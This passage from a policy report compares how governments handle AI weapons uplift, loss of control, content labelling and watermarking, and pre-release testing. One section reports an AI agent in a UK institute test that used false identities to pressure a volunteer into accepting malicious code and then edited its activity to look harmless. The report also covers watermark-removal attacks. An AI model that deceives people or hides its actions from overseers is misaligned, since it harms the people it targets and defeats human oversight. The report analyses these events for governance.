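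About a year earlier, AISI had cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is still the same, criminals could download a model with similar abilities between roughly April and August 2027. Both this and the warning in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years are forecasts. The FBI's notice does not show whether AI could shut down a power station or a waterworks, because the intrusions it describes end with the theft of data.

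### Weapons and the meaning of uplift

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Schwab and colleagues apply the term to advanced AI that significantly increases the ability of states or other groups to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model's answer can be correct and alarming yet provide no uplift, because anyone could have found the same information in a library.

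Researchers can measure uplift by giving two similar groups the same harmless laboratory task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the model. If 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 32 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 12 percentage points. If 20 succeed in each group, there is no measurable uplift, even if the model's answers sound expert.

The public evidence on current models mostly compares them with experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is about a year old, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. Models have improved since, so the results probably understate what the best ones can do today. But a person who wants to build a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so these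 results do not establish how far a beginner would get with a model's help.

These tests establish that models already have relevant expert knowledge, but the claim that someone will use it to kill many people is a forecast. The World Internet Conference makes a similar distinction in its Chinese-led report. It finds that criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems have already caused considerable harm, but puts the spread of dangerous capabilities in a separate category of catastrophic risks, which it considers "insufficiently understood".

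### A dangerous capability or forbidden content

Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents from 2024 in which American officials treated help with weapons as a capability of the model, while a Chinese benchmark treated it as forbidden content. The two approaches can give opposite results. A model that has expert knowledge of dangerous chemicals but always refuses to share it would pass a content test, because its answers contain nothing forbidden. A capability test would reveal the knowledge, because the evaluator would switch off the refusals first. This hidden knowledge matters most in open models, because users can remove the refusals themselves. Conversely, a model that repeats a fact about a toxic gas from a school textbook could fail a strict content test, even though it gives nobody any added ability to make a weapon.

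American rules still take the capability approach. California's Senate Bill 53 counts expert-level help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bill excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from other sources, which puts the idea of uplift into law. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for government evaluations of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks.

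Chinese guidance has moved closer to this view. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds that extremists could gain these abilities from the knowledge in a model's training data and the material it retrieves. Neither version is binding, and China's 2025 standard on basic security for generative services still has testers check samples of a model's answers for forbidden content.

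The most recent Chinese-led text, a report from the World Internet Conference, goes further. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance. An American evaluator could agree with these recommendations. But the report does not represent any country's position, so it is evidence of what Chinese experts think, not of what their government would accept. China and the United States now define this risk more similarly than the 2024 comparison suggests, but their binding rules still require different things of companies.

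### What happened in the British test

Some of the best evidence on loss of control comes from the 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents that the UK institute recorded in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they occurred during a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute found that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

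Agents took such actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this share is not an estimate for products that the public uses, because the test conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty instruction also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents took such actions even in some runs with correct instructions.

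It was also unclear at first whether the agent believed its targets were fictional. The institute replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which makes an innocent misunderstanding a less convincing explanation. By contrast, in four incidents that Anthropic has described from other tests, the testers had incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access.

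Schwab and colleagues' definition of loss of control includes systems that circumvent human oversight and systems that people cannot reliably interrupt or shut down. The agent that disguised its activity is evidence of only the first, since the staff could stop it and no agent tried to break out of the sealed test environment. The incident gives governments good grounds for treating deceptive agents as an existing risk, but they would need different evidence to claim that people could not switch such a system off.

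### One risk in four wordings

Governments that name loss of control do not always mean the same behaviour. Schwab and colleagues found four versions of the risk in their twenty jurisdictions:

- Ethics texts from the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- The AI Assessment Framework of New South Wales, an Australian state, calls for limits on self-replication and for a switch that stops the system in real time.
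- India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines require human approval for critical actions that a system would otherwise take autonomously.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models obliges the provider not to proceed in certain circumstances, after a process of risk assessment.

The four all have different thresholds and triggers. The difference becomes clear if a water company uses an AI agent that obeys every order to stop but does something unwanted before anyone gives one.

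| What the agent does | Emirati texts | New South Wales | India | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies to a customer to obtain a password | Ruled out | Within the limits | Probably allowed | Provider must assess the risk |
| Copies itself to a second server, openly | Allowed | Breaks the limit on self-replication | Probably allowed | Provider must assess the risk |
| Closes a main valve without asking, and nobody is hurt | Allowed | Within the limits | Needed human approval | Provider must assess the risk |

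One of these actions goes against the Emirati text, another against the Australian text and a third against the Indian text. The EU code does not specifically forbid any of them, because it governs how a provider manages a model, not an agent's individual actions. The table somewhat understates the New South Wales framework, which also covers whether a system deceives people or tries to preserve itself. An assessor using it would probably notice the lie, even though the lie breaks neither of the two limits.

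The texts also apply to different organisations. The New South Wales framework is mandatory only for the state's own agencies. The Emirati principles and the Indian guidelines are advisory, and the EU code applies to the providers that signed it. The water company might therefore have no binding duty under any of the four.

These differences would be easier to resolve than the dispute over false information, because the four wordings are compatible and negotiators could combine them in one definition. For example, a government could require both human approval for critical actions and a working stop switch without contradicting the Emirati texts. Negotiators would find it harder to agree on who has to comply and how to check compliance.

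### What governments prohibit

If states considered these risks intolerable, their laws might be expected to forbid them. Schwab and colleagues looked for such rules and found 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI. They sorted them by target:

- 90 forbid a use, such as putting a system to work in a particular way, whatever else it can do.
- 24 forbid a capability, whether or not anyone uses it.
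- 13 forbid a harmful outcome, whatever the system's design or the user's intention.

The distinction between prohibiting capabilities and prohibiting uses is especially important for severe harms, because an authority can test for a capability before a model is released, while punishment after a successful biological attack comes too late. Only about a fifth of the 24 prohibitions on capabilities are in binding law, compared with about half of those on uses. The United Arab Emirates has ten of the 24, Australia six and India three, and all three countries tend to say only that companies "should" avoid something. In the EU, 28 of 29 prohibitions use direct language such as "shall not", but most of them concern uses.

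The researchers also compared the prohibitions with the areas where campaigners want international red lines. They found one prohibition on weapons uplift and none on offensive cyber capability. More than half of the prohibitions in the most severe areas concern loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those are in Emirati texts. In the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights. In these areas, the underlying conduct was often already illegal before generative AI, so legislators only had to extend existing laws.

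Many of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. 56% include no way of detecting a breach, and the share is higher among absolute bans, at 27 of 39. No prohibition on a capability specifies how capable a model must be before the ban applies. Without such a threshold, a ban on "dangerous chemical knowledge" could be interpreted as covering almost any model trained on a chemistry textbook, or as covering no model at all.

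Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing prohibitions may exist in the often secret rules on defence and national security, which their study left out. This is plausible, because intelligence agencies are more likely than consumer regulators to deal with biological weapons. General criminal law, which the study also left out, fills part of the gap too, since building a chemical weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime with or without AI.

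Neither point fully answers the concern. Criminal law applies to the attacker, but it normally doesn't require a provider to find out in advance whether a model would help one. A secret rule, such as a classified instruction on weapons uplift, might bind a provider, but other governments can't verify it or rely on it in negotiations.

Governments also have a good reason not to forbid the AI capabilities used in cyberattacks, because a model that can find a software flaw helps both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the developer who wants to fix it. Horne pointed out that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. A complete ban would take this help away from defenders in countries that obeyed it, while attackers could keep using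 models they had already downloaded. The ability to help build weapons has fewer legitimate uses, although the same knowledge of biology can serve vaccine research.

Governments in the sample are more willing to ask for an assessment than to impose a ban. Schwab and colleagues found 21 provisions on risk assessment that mention cyber risks, 11 that mention weapons uplift and 11 that mention loss of control. But Korea's binding rules on risk assessment mention neither weapons uplift nor loss of control. Most of the provisions that mention either one are in EU texts or direct public authorities to monitor the risk themselves.

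## Labelling of AI-generated content

Labelling rules are much less demanding for AI companies than a ban on dangerous capabilities would be. Since September 2025, new laws in China, South Korea, India, the EU and California have required visible labels or hidden marks on some AI-generated content. These laws rely on the same few techniques but differ on who must use them.

### How the techniques work

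The simplest way to mark an AI-generated image is with a visible label, such as the letters "AI" in a corner. Viewers can read it without any software, but anyone can crop it out.

The generator can also attach metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. To make the metadata trustworthy, the provider's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the whole picture. It then signs the hash, together with a statement that AI made the picture, using a private key that only the provider has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and if somebody has altered the picture, its hash no longer matches the signed one. The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, developed by a coalition of technology and media companies. However, a screenshot copies only the picture, so the metadata is lost.

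An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Developers often create one by training two neural networks together. The first adds a pattern of very slight changes to the pixels, and the second learns to recognise that pattern even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture.

A detector is software that looks for these marks. A mark is good evidence that AI made or altered the content, but a missing mark proves little, because the picture could come from a camera, from a generator that adds no marks, or from one whose marks somebody removed. Forensic detectors look instead for traces that generators leave unintentionally. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) made forensic detectors optional because they were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

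### A watermark in the choice of words

Text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so a hidden mark has to be in the words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a well-known method. Before the model writes each token (a word or fragment of a word), the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two groups. The model then slightly favours one group. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice a pattern. A detector with the key can reconstruct the groups and count the favoured tokens.

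If the groups are equal in size, a person writing without the model would choose a favoured token about half the time. The detector calculates how far the actual count is from this expectation:

z = (favoured tokens observed − favoured tokens expected) / standard deviation

A text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector counts 134, or 67%, z is 34 / 7.1, or about 4.8. Fewer than one in a million human-written texts would score this high.

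If a student paraphrases the text and the count falls to 117, or 58.5%, the z-score drops to 2.4. About one in 120 human texts would reach that score by chance, so a university that treated it as proof would accuse roughly eight in every thousand innocent students. A longer text would provide stronger evidence. With the same 58.5% in 800 tokens, the count would be 468 instead of the expected 400, and z would be 4.8 again.

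The EU's code requires watermarks in free-form text only when the text is longer than 200 tokens. Providers may limit access to the text detector to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because its results can mislead people.

### Who has to label what

| Place | Who must act | Visible label | Hidden mark | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI services, platforms and users who post | Text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes that could mislead | Metadata with the provider and a content number | 1 September 2025 | Set by existing laws |
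| South Korea | Businesses that offer AI products | Realistic images, sound and video | Allowed for other content, if users are told | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
| India | Services with AI tools, large platforms and their users | Realistic images, sound and video | Permanent metadata with an identifier, where feasible | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal protection for users' content |
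| European Union | Providers for hidden marks, deployers for visible labels | Deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Images, sound, video and text | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California | Providers with over 1 million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | Providers must offer users the option | Images, sound and video | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |

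The EU's AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add hidden marks. Deployers got no extra time for visible labels, as DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) points out.

China and the EU differ mainly in their rules for content after it has been made. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generally require visible labels to remain in files that users download. According to Mok's *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), users who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check for labels. Platforms label content as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated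 if they find other traces. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) adds that nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

EU law does not require platforms that merely distribute AI-generated content to mark or label it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) strongly encourage them to preserve existing marks, and the largest platforms may have to deal with deceptive content under the Digital Services Act. Private individuals are also exempt from labelling. If a family puts deepfakes of its members on a Christmas card, the provider of the AI system must mark the pictures, but the family doesn't have to label them. The exemption even covers private individuals who post deepfakes on social media. National law can be stricter. According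 to DLA Piper, it is a crime in France to spread an AI-generated likeness of an identifiable person without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or the person spreading it discloses that it is.

For example, someone might use a popular app to make a realistic video of a collapsing bridge and post it from a private account. In China and India, the app must label the video visibly, the user must declare it, and a large platform must check. In South Korea, only the business behind the app must label the video. In the EU and California, the app must add a hidden mark, but viewers may never learn of it. From January 2027, California's platforms will have to show the information in such marks.

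The laws also cover different kinds of content. India's rules and California's law leave out text. The EU's rules require a hidden mark in an AI-written news article, but no visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission's guidelines exempt AI translations, spelling corrections and source code from hidden marks, but not AI summaries. Removing dust spots from a photograph counts as standard editing and needs no mark, but removing a person in a way that changes the photograph's meaning does.

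Some other governments have narrower or newer rules. Brazil's electoral court requires campaigns to disclose synthetic content, and Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, includes duties to mark AI-generated content. The United States has no general federal labelling law, and the United Kingdom and Japan have no general duty to label AI-generated content.

### Do companies and platforms apply the labels?

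Before most of these laws took effect, compliance with voluntary promises was poor. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators in *Missing the Mark* (2025) and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marks. In autumn 2025, the publication Indicator posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Around the same time, The Washington Post uploaded a video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube indicated to users that the video was artificial, and only in the description, where few people would look.

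These tests are a baseline for judging the new duties in the EU and California, but they do not measure compliance. Some earlier failures would still be legal in the EU, because its marking duty applies to the generator's provider and not to the platform that removes the metadata.

In China, several large companies introduced labels when the labelling rules took effect. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports measures by the developers DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and SenseTime and by the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu. Zhipu's chatbot, for example, displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. These reports are evidence that companies built labelling tools, but they don't show how much of the AI-generated content on Chinese platforms is labelled.

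In the EU, many companies have promised to comply. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the code's section for providers and 192 of its section for deployers, and some organisations have signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section. Midjourney, ByteDance and the company behind Grok are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law and show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The Commission suggests that they compare these methods with the code's and explain any gaps.

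### Do the marks survive?

Marks often disappear by accident. DLA Piper describes how content can lose its metadata at any step as it passes between tools for generation, editing, compression and publication. The EU's code therefore requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, for most images, sound, video and formatted documents. Signatories must test whether their marks, taken together, survive cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning.

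Watermarks survive ordinary changes better than metadata does, but a determined attacker can remove many of them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presents an attack on image watermarks that requires no access to the detector and no knowledge of how the watermark works. The attack reduced the best detection rate to 43%, even for watermarks that alter the structure of an image rather than individual pixels. For text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in a 2023 follow-up that their watermark could survive human paraphrasing, but the detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to find it reliably, far more than most social media posts contain.

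An attacker can also copy a mark onto genuine content. A politician filmed taking a bribe could add an AI watermark to the footage and then cite a detector's result as proof that it was fake. The code requires signatories to test for such copying, but metadata and watermarks are only evidence of where content came from, not of whether it is true.

Marks are most useful against people who are careless or don't know about them, such as a user who shares a picture without wondering where it came from. They protect much less against professional fraudsters, who can remove the marks or use a generator that adds none.

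### Do labels change what people believe?

Evidence suggests that labels have less effect than lawmakers might hope. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds.

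This result matters more for fabricated evidence than for arguments, since a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. Clark and Lewandowsky studied fabricated evidence in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). Participants in three experiments watched a fake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was a deepfake reduced its influence, but even people who believed the warning relied on the video to some extent when judging the person's guilt.

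Labels can also make people doubt true content. In a 2024 experiment by Altay and Gilardi with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Many readers apparently take a label about how content was made as a warning that it may be inaccurate.

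When Meta signed the EU's code, it raised a related concern that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Meta would benefit from fewer rules, but the concern is reasonable. If half the pictures in a feed were labelled, mostly because of harmless edits, users would probably stop noticing the labels on the pictures that mattered. The EU's approach limits this problem by putting hidden marks on most synthetic content and visible labels on much less of it.

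### Is labelling the most widely shared measure?

The five laws in the table cover about 3.4 billion people, roughly 40% of the world's population, under very different political systems. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, none outside the EU had a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models. Two of those jurisdictions, India and South Korea, do have binding labelling rules.

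Schwab and colleagues did not map labelling, so their data can't show how it ranks among all measures. Siddiqui and colleagues rated the overlap between the United States and China on watermarks as only moderate. Criminal laws against child sexual abuse material are more widespread than labelling rules, and many of them cover synthetic images.

The claim is therefore plausible only if it is narrowed to say that labelling is probably the most widely shared binding measure that governments have created specifically for generative AI. Labelling easily passes the naming test and much of the meaning test, because governments broadly agree on what synthetic images, sound and video are. It does less well on the measure test, because one government may require a warning for viewers and another a machine-readable signal. Force also varies widely, with maximum fines ranging from about $20,000 in South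 Korea to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU.

### Could one mark satisfy several laws?

One file with several marks could probably satisfy all five laws, though no single mark could. A provider could start with signed metadata containing its name, the system's name and version, the time, and a number identifying the picture. California requires all of this, and the EU's code encourages most of it. India requires an identifier that can be traced to the tool. China's national standard prescribes its own metadata fields, so the provider would have to add a second record to the same file. An invisible watermark would complete the hidden marks needed for the EU, and a visible label would cover the Chinese, Indian and Korean rules.

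This combination would be lawful in the EU, because the Commission's guidelines permit visible labels on content that doesn't require them. But the provider would label more than most of these laws require, which could add to the overload that Meta described. Adding the visible label only in countries that require it would avoid this, although pictures made in one country also circulate in others.

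Signed metadata already has a common standard, C2PA. The EU code does not name C2PA, but according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, it is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. Watermarks are harder to standardise because each developer has its own method and detector. IPTC points out that a fact-checker currently has to upload a picture to one provider's detector after another.

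Signatories of the EU's code must fix this by 2 February 2027. They can connect their detectors through a common interface, add a public signal that identifies the right detector, build a shared detector, or find a comparable solution. Some companies already cooperate across borders. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI from the US and Kakao from Korea among Google's partners on AI transparency. If such a system works in Europe, other governments could adopt it for their own reasons.

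### Privacy, surveillance and open models

Critics worry that a mark could identify the person who made the content. Even a number that identifies only a picture can do this if the provider records which account requested the picture. A government could then order the provider to reveal who made a satirical video of the president. This risk is greatest in China, where users generally have to register under their real names and the metadata must include a content number. A service there can provide a file without a visible label if the user asks for one, but it must keep a log for at least six months. India's rules allow services to disclose to a victim the identity of the user who broke the law. This helps people harmed by sexual deepfakes but would be dangerous if officials defined the offence broadly.

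The EU's response to this objection is to limit marks to how the content was made. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator in order to mark content. The code also requires online detectors to delete uploaded content immediately after checking it, since a journalist might submit a confidential photograph. These safeguards address the objection fairly well on paper, but they depend on European data protection law. If another country copied the technical standard without that law, its government could require providers to add a user identifier to the marks.

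Marks could also discredit people who use AI for protection. A human rights group might replace a witness's face with a synthetic one, and a government could point to the AI mark to dismiss the whole video as fake. The Commission's guidelines exempt blurring or pixelating a face but require a mark when the face is replaced. A detector that showed which part of the picture AI had changed would help, and the code allows but does not require this.

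Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a more serious problem for enforcement. If separate software adds the watermark, a user can delete that software. Signed metadata is also insecure on a user's own computer, because the user could extract the private key and sign anything with it. The code therefore makes an exception for keys that providers can't protect in local use.

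The EU's marking duty applies to open-source AI systems but not to models released on their own, although the Commission encourages developers to build a watermark into the model. The model's parameters then produce the mark, so users can't remove it by deleting a few lines of software, but further training can weaken or erase it. For open-source systems, the code of practice only requires signatories to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata.

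Supporters of labelling reply that most people use commercial apps, where the provider controls the software, so marks can still cover a large share of ordinary content. This is a good reason to require marks, but content made to deceive people is the least likely to carry them. Banning open models would partly solve this problem, but it would seriously harm researchers and small companies.

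## Risk assessment and testing

Risk assessments and tests are used to find out what a model could do, ideally before it harms anyone. Most governments that regulate general-purpose AI mention them, but few require them by law. Governments also disagree on who should do the testing and what counts as a good result.

### What each method can show

In a risk assessment of a model that can answer advanced biology questions, a company would work out who might misuse the model, what harm could follow and how likely that harm is. It would then decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. An assessment can cover harms that nobody can safely test, such as an epidemic, but it relies heavily on judgement.

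A capability test measures what a model can do, for instance with questions about laboratory work. A correct answer is good evidence of an ability, unless the model saw the question in training. Wrong answers are less conclusive, because the model might have succeeded with clearer instructions or more time to reason. Evaluators therefore adjust the instructions and settings to measure the model's ability fairly, a process known as elicitation.

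Evaluators can also inflate the score if they adjust the instructions using the same questions that they use for the final result. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a network of testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and saving 20–30% for the final score. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 to explore, 75 to adjust and 22 for the score. If the model then answered 11 of the 22 correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%, a range too wide to separate models with similar success rates.

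In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, a tester might disguise a forbidden request as a scene from a novel. Such testing can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none, since a later attacker may be more skilled.

An audit checks whether claims about a model or a company are true. An outside auditor might repeat some of the company's tests or inspect its records. This can confirm that the company did what it promised, but if the promised tests were poor, a clean audit is little evidence of safety.

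Experts rate assessments and independent audits before release highly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists on 27 measures and four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70–86% agreed that pre-release assessments would be effective, and 62–87% agreed that independent pre-release audits would be. But the survey assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them, so the results reflect what experts think good testing could achieve and are not evidence of how well current testing works. Only about 8% of the respondents worked in industry.

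### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

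The article does not specify the tests. Those details are in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which according to the European Commission is relevant only to a small number of providers. A provider that signs the code goes through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose and decides in advance what level of each risk it would accept.
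2. It tests the model, using methods that bring out its full abilities.
3. It has independent outside evaluators test the model as well.
4. It compares the results with its own limits and adds safeguards if necessary.
5. It sends the authorities a report on the model before release and updates it as the risks change.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the rules on elicitation require signatories to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. For example, if criminals could retrain a downloadable model to remove its refusals, the evaluators should try that too.

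The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exceptions to the rule on outside evaluators. A signatory does not need an outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exception avoids needless repetition, but it relies partly on benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores can behave differently under attack.

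Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way, and the Commission can fine any provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

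### Filing and pass marks in China

China's procedure covers more services and has much more precise pass marks. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise society. The provider tests the service itself or hires someone else to. It then submits the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration. The provincial office can run its own tests before it passes the application to the national authority.

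A technical document from February 2024, by the national standards committee on cybersecurity, set the figures. A national standard succeeded it in November 2025 and kept the same general approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, from undermining the socialist system to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and requires these tests:

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
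| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as Chinese politics, history and ethnic groups, where a cautious provider might block too much.

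These figures make results easy to compare, but all failures count equally. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass, whether those answers contained mild stereotypes or instructions for making a poison. Like other tests of content, these would also miss a dangerous ability in a model that reliably refuses to use it. Still, the filing matters because a provider that fails can't lawfully launch the service.

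### South Korea and California

South Korea's Framework Act requires companies with especially powerful AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up monitoring for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The Enforcement Decree limits this duty to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect in January 2026, Korean officials said no existing model met all these conditions.

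California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers with a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and annual revenue over $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not prescribe a test or require official approval, but a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

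This arrangement adapts easily to new kinds of risk, because the company can change its tests without waiting for a legislature. But it gives the company a reason to promise little, and the law sets no minimum standard for the tests in the company's framework. The state can also fine the company for failing to publish or send required documents, making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, or failing to report critical safety incidents.

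### One model under three thresholds

The number of operations depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens of training data, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2.1 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is five times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but only half of the Korean and Californian threshold.

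| Training operations | European Union | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Basic duties for general-purpose models | Outside the strictest class | Not covered |
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Outside the strictest class | Not covered |
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Covered if it meets the other conditions | Covered; full duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |

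In the EU, the provider of the model in the middle row must notify the Commission within two weeks and evaluate the model under Article 55, unless it can show that the model does not carry systemic risk. In South Korea and California, the provider has none of the special duties described above for the same model.

Regulators use the number of training operations because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the finished model. But this number is an indirect measure of risk. If better methods let a company train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the model would fall into the top row of the table and below all three thresholds. Models can also become more capable after training if users give them better tools or more time to reason.

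The EU partly solves this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify this. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea combine a threshold with such a power. In most of the others, a rule covers a model if it matches a written description, so a provider can't use a number to work out whether the rule applies.

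### Voluntary tests, purchasing rules and toolkits

The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. A few weeks earlier, AI agents had broken into companies' systems. NIST has also launched a platform that grades models in selected areas with data that are not available elsewhere, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Unpublished data help because a model can score well on a public test just by having seen the questions in training.

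Testing by the UK AI Security Institute is voluntary too. Developers choose which models to submit, and the institute can't make them change anything. Cooperation gives the testers access and information that an outsider might never get, but a developer that expects a bad result can stop cooperating.

Japan uses government procurement to require checks on generative AI. Its 2026 guideline on buying and using the technology includes check sheets for suppliers, a verification step before an agency puts a system into use, and a new check after any major update to the model, because an update can suddenly change a system's behaviour. Suppliers must meet these requirements to sell to the government, but the requirements don't apply to companies that sell only to private customers.

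Singapore publishes tools that anyone can use. Its AI Verify framework names specific technical attacks to try, and its 2026 Starter Kit covers applications built on language models. Testing an application can reveal problems that a test of the model would miss. For example, employers using a tool to screen job applicants could disagree about what error rate is acceptable, because some may worry most about missing strong candidates and others about letting weak ones through. Using these tools is voluntary, although Singapore has proposed a basic set of required safety tests.

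### Many rules, few duties and hardly any pass marks

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only six are in binding law. Four of these six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and two of those four, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model.

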